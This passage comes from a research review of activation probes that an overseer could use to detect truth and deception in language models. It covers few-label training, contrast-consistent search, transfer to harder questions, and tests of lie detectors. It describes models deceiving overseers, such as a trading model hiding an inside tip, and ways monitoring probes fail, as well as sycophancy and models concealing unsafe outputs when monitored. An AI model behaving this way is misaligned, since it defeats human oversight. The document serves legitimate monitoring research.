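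These gains are averages over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC, and an overseer with three positive examples could hardly identify those designs in advance. The advantage also didn't clearly extend to another kind of spam, text messages, where the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the few real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with this synthetic spam worked best and raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the real examples would have. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling worked best. Increasing the positives ten or twenty times made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples, presumably because the probes began to fit the style of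 the synthetic text. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, though not at every step up in size.

They acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, that some of the synthetic emails were close to copies of one another, and that they probed only one layer per model. The first limit matters most here, because a concept that appears constantly in a model's training data is likely to be easy for a probe to find.

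Probes for truth also seem to need few examples from each dataset. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), probes trained on 10 examples from each dataset did about as well as probes trained on 800 from each. But the examples came from many datasets, so they still covered many kinds of question, and Checkervarty (2026) suggests in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that this coverage is what matters.

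Checkervarty, an independent researcher, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. On Gemma-3-27B, the median probe needed 22 examples to get halfway to its best performance for each of the first two concepts, but 164 for instruction following. Checkervarty then divided each concept into kinds. The kinds of failure to follow an instruction include refusing without good reason and contradicting a document the user supplied. When the training and test examples were of the same kind, 7 to 11 examples were enough to get halfway for all three concepts.

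How well a probe transferred from one kind of conversation to others depended on the concept. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had a median AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instruction following, the median was 0.80, and it fell to 0.59 with real conversations in place of synthetic ones. If truth resembles the high-stakes concept, a probe trained on 20 labels from one subject could work on many others. If it resembles instruction following, an overseer would need perhaps ten labels for every kind of question, and couldn't get them for the kinds that nobody can label.

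McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and then added a few real ones from the setting where the probe would be used. Adding as few as 32 real examples noticeably improved performance. The synthetic data helped most when real examples were scarce, and still helped a little with 256 of them. The simplest of the three best probe designs, which averages the activations over all tokens, performed best on small training sets. More flexible designs overtook it only with more data.

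A probe might also need fewer labels if it had better features to choose from. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few, often interpretable, features out of many thousands. If one of them represented "this statement is true", a probe would only have to select it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets with 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding probes trained on these features to a set of standard methods brought no average improvement at any training size.

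Kantamneni and colleagues found one case where bad labels did less harm to a classifier restricted to a single such feature. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the original labels. They trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the sentences that seemed to be mislabelled. The single-feature classifier did considerably better than logistic regression on these sentences, probably because it was less able to fit the mistakes. Since systematic errors in the labels favour the human simulator, this result gives some support for using few labels and checking them well.

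### Asking the question before probing

A probe normally reads activations that the model produced for some other purpose. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) instead ran the model again on the same passage, followed by a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and probed the last token before the reply. They call this prompted probing. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information at that token, so that a probe needs fewer labelled examples to find it.

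Prompted probes were tested on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and detecting wrong answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4o. They did better than ordinary probes on the last token, and the difference was largest when labels were scarcest. However, they require extra computation for every passage.

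An overseer with very few labels could instead ask the model directly and measure how much more likely it is to answer "Yes" than "No". This was a strong baseline, and probes outperformed it only with enough training data. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and tended to make the answers worse on harassment and violence. But on SimpleQA, all the probing methods did substantially better than asking the model.

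The SimpleQA result comes closest to detecting falsehoods that people would miss, but the way Tillman and Mossing selected the questions is a problem. They sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time. All the answers to a given question therefore have the same label, and a probe could do well just by detecting that the question concerns something the model has learned little about. Such a probe would not help choose between a true and a false answer to the same question.

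Prompted probing also seems riskier when the model is not trustworthy. Tillman and Mossing read the activations about three quarters of the way through the network, immediately before the model outputs "Yes" or "No". In the quirky models, probes on late layers sometimes tracked the upcoming output instead of the truth. Tillman and Mossing also worry that a model that has learned to cover up unsafe outputs might do so when given the monitoring question, a cue that probing without an additional prompt does not give.

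### Training a probe with no labels

Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, trains a probe without truth labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For the question "Is 22+59=237?", let p(Yes) be the probe's probability that the version ending in "Yes" is true, and p(No) its probability that the version ending in "No" is true.

Without the subtraction of the average "Yes" and "No" vectors, a probe could simply detect the last word and give every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0. Such a probe would be perfectly consistent and would contain no information about truth. After the subtraction, the search looks for the w and b that minimise the following loss, averaged over all contrast pairs:

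loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The squared bracket measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it wouldn't penalise a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The remaining part measures confidence by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities. The 0.5 probe therefore gets a loss of 0 + 0.25, while a probe that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" gets 0 + 0.01. The confidence part alone wouldn't penalise a probe that gives 0 to both versions, but the consistency part adds a penalty of 1 in that case.

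A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" also has a loss of 0.01, even though it marks the false sum as true. Reversing the signs of w and b flips all of a consistent probe's classifications without changing the loss. The search can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe with 30% accuracy would be reported as having 70%.

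An overseer would need labels to choose the probe's sign, and one label may not be enough because the probe makes mistakes. If the probe is right on 71% of questions when its sign is correct, one randomly chosen label gives the correct sign 71% of the time. Taking the majority over five labels raises this to 85%, and over 25 labels to about 99%.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way, in principle, to tell without labels which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the combined claim that both are true must also be false. The group that contains this combined claim is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate combined claims and the groups reflect truth.

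Averaged over five models, contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression with a full set of labels reached 83.7%. Contrast-consistent search sometimes did well when trained on a single contrast pair, though results varied widely between datasets. For that test, Burns and colleagues used the prompt wording on which the model's own answers were most accurate, which can't be identified without labels.

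The loss also leaves a linear probe many possible directions. Perfect consistency requires only that the score of the "Yes" version be the negative of the score of the "No" version. With 600 contrast pairs and vectors of 4,096 entries, at least 3,496 independent directions satisfy this exactly. Rewarding confidence does little to narrow the choice. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that a linear probe's confidence depends only on the size of its weights, so multiplying them all by a large number increases it. The direction the search finds therefore depends partly on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, avoid this dependence by optimising a relative measure of consistency, which turns the search into a standard matrix problem with an exact solution. This makes the search more stable, but the probes'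 performance is similar to that of the original method.

### Combining labels with consistency

If an overseer needs some labels anyway, she might as well use them to choose the direction too. EleutherAI tried this with VINC-S, whose name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It builds on contrastive representation clustering, whose search for the direction of greatest variance has more to do with negation than it appears to. If A is the score of a statement and B the score of its negation, then

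Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A direction that makes the left side large is one where scores vary widely and where a high score for a statement tends to go with a low score for its negation. VINC-S gives each of these two properties its own weight and adds two more. Paraphrases of a statement should get similar scores, and the labelled true examples should lie far from the labelled false ones. Each property corresponds to a matrix, and the probe is the vector w of length 1 that maximises

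wᵀ (α A_variance + β A_invariance + γ A_consistency + σ A_supervision) w

The solution is the top eigenvector of the combined matrix, which standard algorithms find without a random search. If σ is the only weight above zero, this gives the difference-in-means probe. Equal weights on variance and consistency alone give contrastive representation clustering. Since w and −w do equally well, labels still have to determine the sign.

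EleutherAI judged the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. On the quirky models, probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones reached an average AUROC of 0.648 over all layers with the best settings, compared with 0.63 for difference-in-means and 0.611 for contrastive representation clustering. EleutherAI found those settings by trying many combinations on the benchmark itself, so the result probably overstates even this small lead. Rewarding consistency under negation, the idea behind contrast-consistent search, made the probes worse. Rewarding variance helped, and the labels were no more useful.

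The method may have been at a disadvantage because the probes read activations at an answer token that the quirky models had not seen during fine-tuning. Still, these results give little reason to prefer it to plain difference-in-means. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) suggests, as future work, training without labels and using a small labelled set only to tune a setting of the training objective.

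### Learning the wrong feature from few labels

When a probe needs few labels, some feature separates the labelled examples clearly, but it may not be the feature the overseer wants. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Ordinary logistic regression had picked up the same cue. The high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a similar weakness. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

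Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, the activations encode truth with a separation of 4 noise units and a popular belief with a separation of 6, and the two agree on every trusted label. With 10 examples per class and noise in 50 dimensions, a difference-in-means probe has an AUROC of almost exactly 1 on new questions where truth and the popular belief agree. Where the popular belief is wrong, its AUROC is about 0.036, so it nearly always ranks the false statement higher. Unlimited labels on which the two agree would remove the remaining random error and lower this AUROC to 0.025. Only labelled examples on which they disagree would turn the probe towards the truth.

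## From easy questions to harder ones and other subjects

Premise 3 is that a probe trained on easy questions will still work on harder ones. The main reason to expect this is that a model may represent truth in the same way for every statement. If the same direction separates both "Lyon is in France" and an obscure true claim about organic chemistry from their false counterparts, then labels for statements about cities are enough to find the direction for chemistry. But if each subject or type of question has its own direction, a probe can classify every easy question correctly and still do no better than chance on the hard ones.

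### The case for a single direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the best-known evidence for a general truth direction. They used datasets of short, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on the others, even when the sentences had a different structure. They also shifted activations along the direction to test whether the model uses it. Shifts along difference-in-means directions strongly affected whether the model treated a statement as true.

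A probe might pass a transfer test for a trivial reason, such as a word that happens to be common in true statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training classifiers on the text alone, using counts of short sequences of letters and words. A probe has to beat this baseline before its score is evidence about the model. Within the two datasets that compare numbers, the classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score is almost no evidence about the model. Between datasets, the classifiers were at chance. When trained on the number datasets and tested on Spanish translations, they scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the classifiers scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96 to 0.99.

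Garg's result rules out wording as the explanation for this transfer. The second test also makes it unlikely that the probe only detects whether two names belong together, like "Lyon" and "France", because such a probe would get the negated half of its training set wrong. But the result doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or what most people believe, because most people are right about where Lyon is.

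In a wider comparison in 2024, researchers trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using 8 methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers. Of the probes at middle and late layers, 36% reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the test dataset. The best one reached about 92%. This is good evidence that some directions work across many subjects. However, most of the probes did not generalize this well, and finding the best one required labels from all the other datasets, which an overseer wouldn't have for questions that nobody can answer.

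Results were less encouraging on GENIES, an earlier benchmark from *Generalization Analogies* (2023) by Clymer and colleagues. It tests whether models trained to judge answers to one kind of instruction can judge answers to another kind. Methods that used internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still often failed to distinguish following an instruction from behaviour that merely resembles it.

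### Why probes fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on plain statements can fail to transfer to negated ones. They tested probes from earlier research on the same statements with "not" added, and accuracy fell by roughly 20%. A person who knows that Lyon is in France also knows that "Lyon is not in France" is false, so a probe that fails here has evidently learned something other than truth.

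Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise and an average that depends on the topic, the activation is then roughly

activation ≈ average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The other vector, t_P, has the coefficient τ·p, which is +1 for both "Lyon is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Lyon is not in France" (false and negated). t_P therefore encodes whether the claim would be true without the "not".

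A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, true and false examples differ along t_G − t_P. The gap between their scores is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, does no better than guessing if they are equally long, and ranks false statements above true ones if t_P is longer. For example, suppose t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2), and the average activation is zero. The probe is w = (1, 2). A true negated statement has the activation (1, −2) and a score of −3, while a false one has the activation (−1, 2) and a score of 3. A probe with w = (1, 0) would classify both correctly.

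The lengths of these vectors vary with depth, and how well probes generalise to negated statements varies with them, as the formula predicts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other statements of that kind, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger et al. studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle of the network, t_G accounted for more than t_P, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

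Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures to generalize to the model instead of the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested each on negated statements about the same topic. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

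They may well be right, but they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. A probe there could easily fail on two topics and succeed a few layers later. More capable models might also separate the two directions in an earlier layer. Testing one layer per model can't distinguish these explanations.

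Negation is a fairly mild problem for an overseer because anyone who can label a statement can also label its negation. Training on both makes the t_P parts cancel and leaves t_G. But the probes at layers 4 to 10 looked perfect on the questions they were trained for, so an overseer who didn't think of testing negated statements would have seen no sign of trouble. This is more worrying, because there may be other changes like negation that she wouldn't think of either.

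### From plain statements to exam questions

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple statements work on question answering. The statements covered the six topics, including animal classes, chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors. One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. Another used trivia questions from TriviaQA, for which Llama-3.1-8B generated free-form answers.

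The probes did better than guessing on both, and usually did better still when the prompt contained a few worked examples. On MMLU, giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference. The probes also generally outperformed probes trained on about 4,000 question-answer pairs from MMLU itself. This is encouraging for premise 3, because it means clean labels for easy statements can be more useful than labels for the harder questions an overseer cares about. However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, which is a very low bar.

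Their filtering experiment shows more clearly how useful the probe is. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, of which 55.3% were correct overall, and kept those that the probe classified as true. The probe kept 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of these were correct. These figures imply that about 80% of the rejected answers were wrong and that the probe rejected only 7% of the correct ones, but also that it caught only about 35% of the wrong answers. It would be reasonable to recheck an answer that a probe like this rejects, but an answer it keeps is only somewhat more likely to be correct than an unfiltered one.

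Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used far fewer labels. They averaged the difference between the activations for the right answer and those for the wrong ones over 50 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset. They used the resulting direction to choose answers in other datasets, and compared the accuracy with that of choosing the answer the model gives the highest probability. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three small models.

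| Test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |

The gains in world history are notable because the labels came from science questions. HellaSwag tests the choice of the most natural ending to a passage, so there is no particular reason to expect a truth direction to help. The TruthfulQA result is more concerning. Its questions target common misconceptions, and 50 labels from TruthfulQA itself raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points on the same models. Either the science labels missed most of what distinguishes a true answer from a popular mistake, or the probe learned from the TruthfulQA labels to recognize the style of that dataset's true answers, which may be more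 cautious. A text-only baseline like Garg's would help distinguish these explanations.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried their science direction on TriviaQA, without success. The model generated five answers per question, and they used the direction to choose one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's default answer and 46.7% for always choosing a correct answer when the five included one. They attribute the failure to format, because the model's answers were often whole sentences while the labelled ones were a few words long. Bao and colleagues used worked examples to keep the answers short, which may be why their filter worked on the same dataset.

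### Whether each task has its own direction

The strongest evidence against a single direction comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers right or wrong, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict the mark. The probes for three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's datasets. Those for biology and for mathematical word problems mostly didn't transfer to other subjects.

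More varied training data didn't solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A more complex classifier with 16 small networks was no better. Even the best weighted sum of the six other probes, with weights chosen using labels from the seventh dataset, didn't match the probe trained on that dataset. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports better transfer after training on over 40 datasets, so six may be too few.

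One probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as seven separate ones, so a single set of weights can work for very different tasks if it is trained on labels from each. This is of little help to an overseer who has no labels for one kind of question.

Both Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues argue that the truth directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, meaning at right angles. They measure this by the cosine between two probes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. But low cosines are weaker evidence than they appear, because error in the estimated directions also lowers them. In the earlier illustration with noise in 4,096 dimensions, 100 examples per class gave an AUROC of 0.87. Suppose two researchers each train such a probe on separate samples from the same task. Each probe contains the true difference plus its own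 random error, so the expected cosine between them is about

D² / (D² + 2k/n) = 16 / (16 + 82) = 0.16

The two probes would look nearly orthogonal even though they estimate the same direction. A fair comparison would therefore include the cosine between probes trained on two halves of one dataset.

Armstrong and colleagues found that in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC-Challenge and MMLU biology had a cosine below 0.16, but the ARC direction still raised accuracy in biology by 20.4 points. The direction estimated from MMLU's own small set of biology questions brought no gain, probably because it was too noisy. Azizian and colleagues found that probes with higher cosines transfer better, but the correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation. They also call probes with cosines below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, although two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically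 have a cosine of about 0.02.

This objection doesn't affect the transfer failures themselves, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly. They also show how such failures can make an overseer's cut-off unreliable. They used conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off from labelled examples so that the probe accepts at most a chosen share of wrong answers, here 30%. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the labelled ones. On unseen tasks, the standard method accepted 25% of wrong answers on average, but in a fifth of cases it accepted 47% or more. A stricter version for multiple tasks accepted an average of 9% of wrong answers, but only 24% of correct ones.

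### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

These studies seem to contradict each other partly because they probe for different things. Marks and Tegmark give the model a statement someone else wrote and train the probe to detect whether the statement is true. Azizian and colleagues have the model write an answer and train the probe to detect whether that answer is correct.

If a model that can add reads "22 + 59 = 71", its activations may well encode that the statement is false. But if the model is asked for the sum and outputs 71 because it failed to carry the one, its activations may contain nothing that marks 71 as wrong. A probe trained on many such mistakes can still do better than guessing by detecting that the model is uncertain or that the question is unusual. But uncertainty about a biology question may look quite different in the activations from a slip in a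 word problem, and there is no strong reason to expect one direction to detect both.

Latent knowledge is closer to the first case, because the model represents the right answer and outputs a different one. The failures that Azizian and colleagues report are therefore weaker evidence against premise 3 than the paper's title suggests. They still matter, because an overseer who checks a model's answers will see both honest mistakes and answers that the model represents as false, and she won't know which is which. A probe that detects only answers the model represents as false would classify many honest mistakes as true.

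The trivia experiments of Bao and colleagues mix the two cases, because the probe learned from statements that other people wrote but filtered the model's own answers. They sampled many answers per question with some randomness, so the model could probably have recognised a number of the wrong ones as wrong, and such a probe has the best chance of catching those.

### Changing the wording

Harder questions also tend to look different from easy ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of appearance alone by altering true and false statements without changing the facts. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, put the words in an odd order, or translated the text into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly.

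True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became more unusual. On a dataset of simple statements, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and steadily lost accuracy. The same happened with questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form. Translation was particularly damaging even though it didn't raise perplexity. Haller and colleagues give two very different rates of decline for what seems to be the same model and dataset, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

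This experiment tests premise 1 more than premise 3, because Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data. When accuracy fell, it was because the information itself had become harder to read, not because a probe had learned the wrong direction from the original text. Negation was an exception. A multi-layer probe trained afresh on negated statements separated them as well as it had the originals, which supports the view that the information survives negation and that the old probe fails because it uses the wrong direction.

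An overseer can correct typing errors and put a question into a standard form before using a probe, but she can't do much about unusual content. A claim about a new chemical process will be improbable text however she phrases it. If probes lose accuracy because text is unfamiliar, they will be least reliable on the claims she most needs to check.

### Adding steps to the question

Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty more systematically by keeping the subject fixed and increasing the number of steps needed to decide whether a statement is true. Six tasks use facts about cities and three use arithmetic. The examples below are invented but have the same form.

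| Task | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Lyon is in France. |
| F1 | one fact, negated | Lyon is not in Norway. |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Lyon is in France and Bonn is in Germany. |
| F3 | count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Lyon, Nice. |
| F4 | count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Bonn, Oslo, Cologne, Rome, Madrid. |
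| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Bonn, Athens, Cologne, Rome, Madrid, Oslo. |
| A1 | one operation | 22 + 59 = 81 |
| A2 | two operations | (22 + 59) − 4 = 77 |
| A3 | three operations | (22 + 59) / (12 − 3) = 9 |

At layer 25, a probe trained on F0 also works well on F1 and F2. It still does reasonably well on F3, probably because the model can check the two cities separately and doesn't need to count.

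Transfer largely fails at F4, where a probe trained on F3 has an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for one trained on F4 itself. The F3 probe's improvement over chance (0.5) is about 22% of the F4 probe's. When Poulis and colleagues tried lists of three and four cities, even a probe trained on the task itself lost accuracy at three, and a fourth city made little further difference, so the need to count seems to matter more than sentence length. Probes trained on the simpler tasks also do poorly on F5, where the activations of true and false statements overlap almost completely.

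In arithmetic, probes stop generalizing to harder questions sooner. The truth of A1 statements becomes readable only in later layers, because the model has to compute the sum before comparing it with the stated answer. An A1 probe then does well on A1 and also has an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, so arithmetic and geography can share a direction when each takes only a step or two. But the A1 probe does much worse on A2 and worse again on A3. Even a probe trained on A2 scores below 0.65 on A3.

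A failure on A3 could mean either that the probe uses the wrong direction or that the model never worked out the answer. The second explanation is quite plausible for a model with eight billion parameters that processes the whole expression in one pass, without writing down intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so we can't tell which explanation is right. F4 is better evidence against premise 3, because the 0.82 shows that the activations contain a good deal of information about the answer, and the probe trained on easier statements misses most of it. Some of the 0.82 might come from surface cues, such as which counts are common in the data, and Garg's method could check that too.

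The prompt also affects the probes. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the probes pointed in quite different directions from those trained on the bare statement. Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved, with the A1 probe rising from 0.96 to 1.0 on F0 to F2 and the A2 probe reaching 0.96. Replacing the question with a random phrase didn't improve transfer, and the question itself didn't help with the counting tasks. The question also introduces the risk of prompted probing, since a probe at layer 25 of 32, just before the reply, might detect the coming "yes" or "no" instead of the truth.

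### Rare facts and answers that must be computed

The results make more sense if we separate two kinds of hard question. Some questions require a fact that few people know, such as the chemical symbol for thallium. If the model stored that fact during training, retrieving it may be no harder than retrieving the location of Lyon. Other questions involve only familiar facts but require a calculation, a count or a chain of inferences.

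The evidence for premise 3 is fairly good for rare facts. Probes trained on simple statements also work on exam and trivia questions, a direction from school science helps with world history, and even Azizian and colleagues' probes transfer among general-knowledge datasets, including the deliberately hard SimpleQA. The evidence is poor for computed answers, where probes do clearly worse after only one or two additional steps.

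The quirky models seem to be an exception, since probes trained on easy sums also worked on hard ones. But the hard sums used the same single operation as the easy ones, with larger numbers, and the models had trained on thousands of statements of exactly that form. Neither condition holds for A2 or A3.

Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, are more optimistic about easy labels. They trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, measuring difficulty in several ways, including school grade. One of their methods was a linear classifier on the model's activations. Training on easy questions often worked about as well as training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues also point out that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, which fits the finding of Bao and colleagues that simple statements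 made better training data than MMLU.

Their questions came from ARC (science exams), the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, StrategyQA (questions that require several inferences), and GSM8K (multi-step math word problems). Some of the hard questions therefore required more steps, not just rarer facts, so the distinction between these two kinds of difficulty doesn't fully explain why this study's results differ from the failures on F4 and A2. The results may also differ because a model trained on easy examples can still work through a harder problem, whereas a probe can only read what the model has already computed at one token.

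Questions that are hard for an overseer are ones that people can't answer, but they may be easy for the model. This makes probes more promising for rare facts than for long calculations or complicated plans. For calculations and plans, the overseer might do better to have the model write out its steps and apply the probe to each one, so that every statement the probe judges is closer to A1 than to A3. None of these experiments tests that approach. It would miss errors in how the steps fit together, and it works only if the written steps are the ones the model's answer depends on.

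## From truthful answers to untruthful ones

Premise 4 is that a probe trained where the model answers truthfully still works where its output is false. Probes on the quirky models generalized this way fairly well, but Mallen and colleagues had planted those errors to test probes. Models also output falsehoods for other reasons, and in some of these cases the activations may not contain the correct answer.

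### Six ways an output can be false

| Source of the falsehood | Invented example | Does the model hold the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model guesses the birth year of a minor painter. | No |
| Imitation of human error | The model repeats that people use only a tenth of their brains. | Sometimes |
| Agreement with the user | A user with a doctorate says the answer is A, and the model drops its earlier answer, C. | Often, though perhaps only as a weak preference |
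| Instructed lying | Told to play a liar, the model says that Lyon is in Norway. | Yes, if it answers correctly without the instruction |
| Trained-in censorship | The model denies a well-documented massacre. | Often |
| Strategic deception | A trading model hides from its manager that it acted on an inside tip. | Yes |

Premise 4 doesn't cover ignorance, because the model has no correct answer to recover. When the model repeats a human error, whether it also has the correct answer depends on what it learned. If nearly all its training text repeats a misconception, the model may have stored the misconception as fact. If the text also contained corrections, the model may represent both the truth and the popular belief, in which case there is a correct answer to elicit.

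A model that answers correctly and then switches to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy, does not necessarily have latent knowledge of the right answer, because a model that was almost undecided may change its answer for little reason. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried 12 ways of getting open models to lie and found that a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random. When they had GPT-5 recheck their labels, 46% of those in one sycophancy setting proved unstable.

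Instructed lies are the easiest to study, since a researcher can remove the instruction and confirm that the model then answers correctly. But Hopkins and colleagues note that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs while in the role. A censored model may have learned the forbidden facts from its early training text, before its developer trained it to deny them. Strategic deception gives the best reason to expect that the model represents the correct answer, because the deception depends on it. For example, a trading model can hardly conceal an inside tip reliably without representing that it received one.

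### Probes for truth and probes for deception

Many of the relevant experiments train a probe to detect whether the model is deceiving someone, not whether its statement is true. Suppose a company recalls a medicine because of contamination, and its inspectors also found some torn labels. A model instructed to protect the company tells a customer, "Our inspectors found a problem with the labels." A truth probe should give this statement a high score because it is true, but a deception probe should flag it because the model is using it to mislead the customer.

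An overseer who wants the answer to a question needs a truth probe. A deception probe can flag a reply as untrustworthy, but she can infer the correct answer from that only when there are two possible answers.

The two kinds of probe learn from different labels. The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) explains how its training data work. Each of 306 true facts appears twice, as the reply of an assistant that the system prompt (an opening instruction that sets the model's role) describes as either honest or deceptive. The last five words are missing, so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations for the remaining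 words. Those words are the same in both versions, so the training data contrast the presence and absence of an instruction to deceive, rather than true and false statements.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran an experiment that shows how much this can matter. They had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 short answers to yes-or-no questions. Half were the characters' false answers, and half were the true answers that the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

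In their first test, every answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the character. In the second, they inserted both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Labels used in training | Answers after their own prompts | Both answers after the character's prompt |
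|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | true or false | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Statements in a conversation | true or false | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | instructed to be honest or deceptive | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" | honest or lying | 0.90 | 0.33 |
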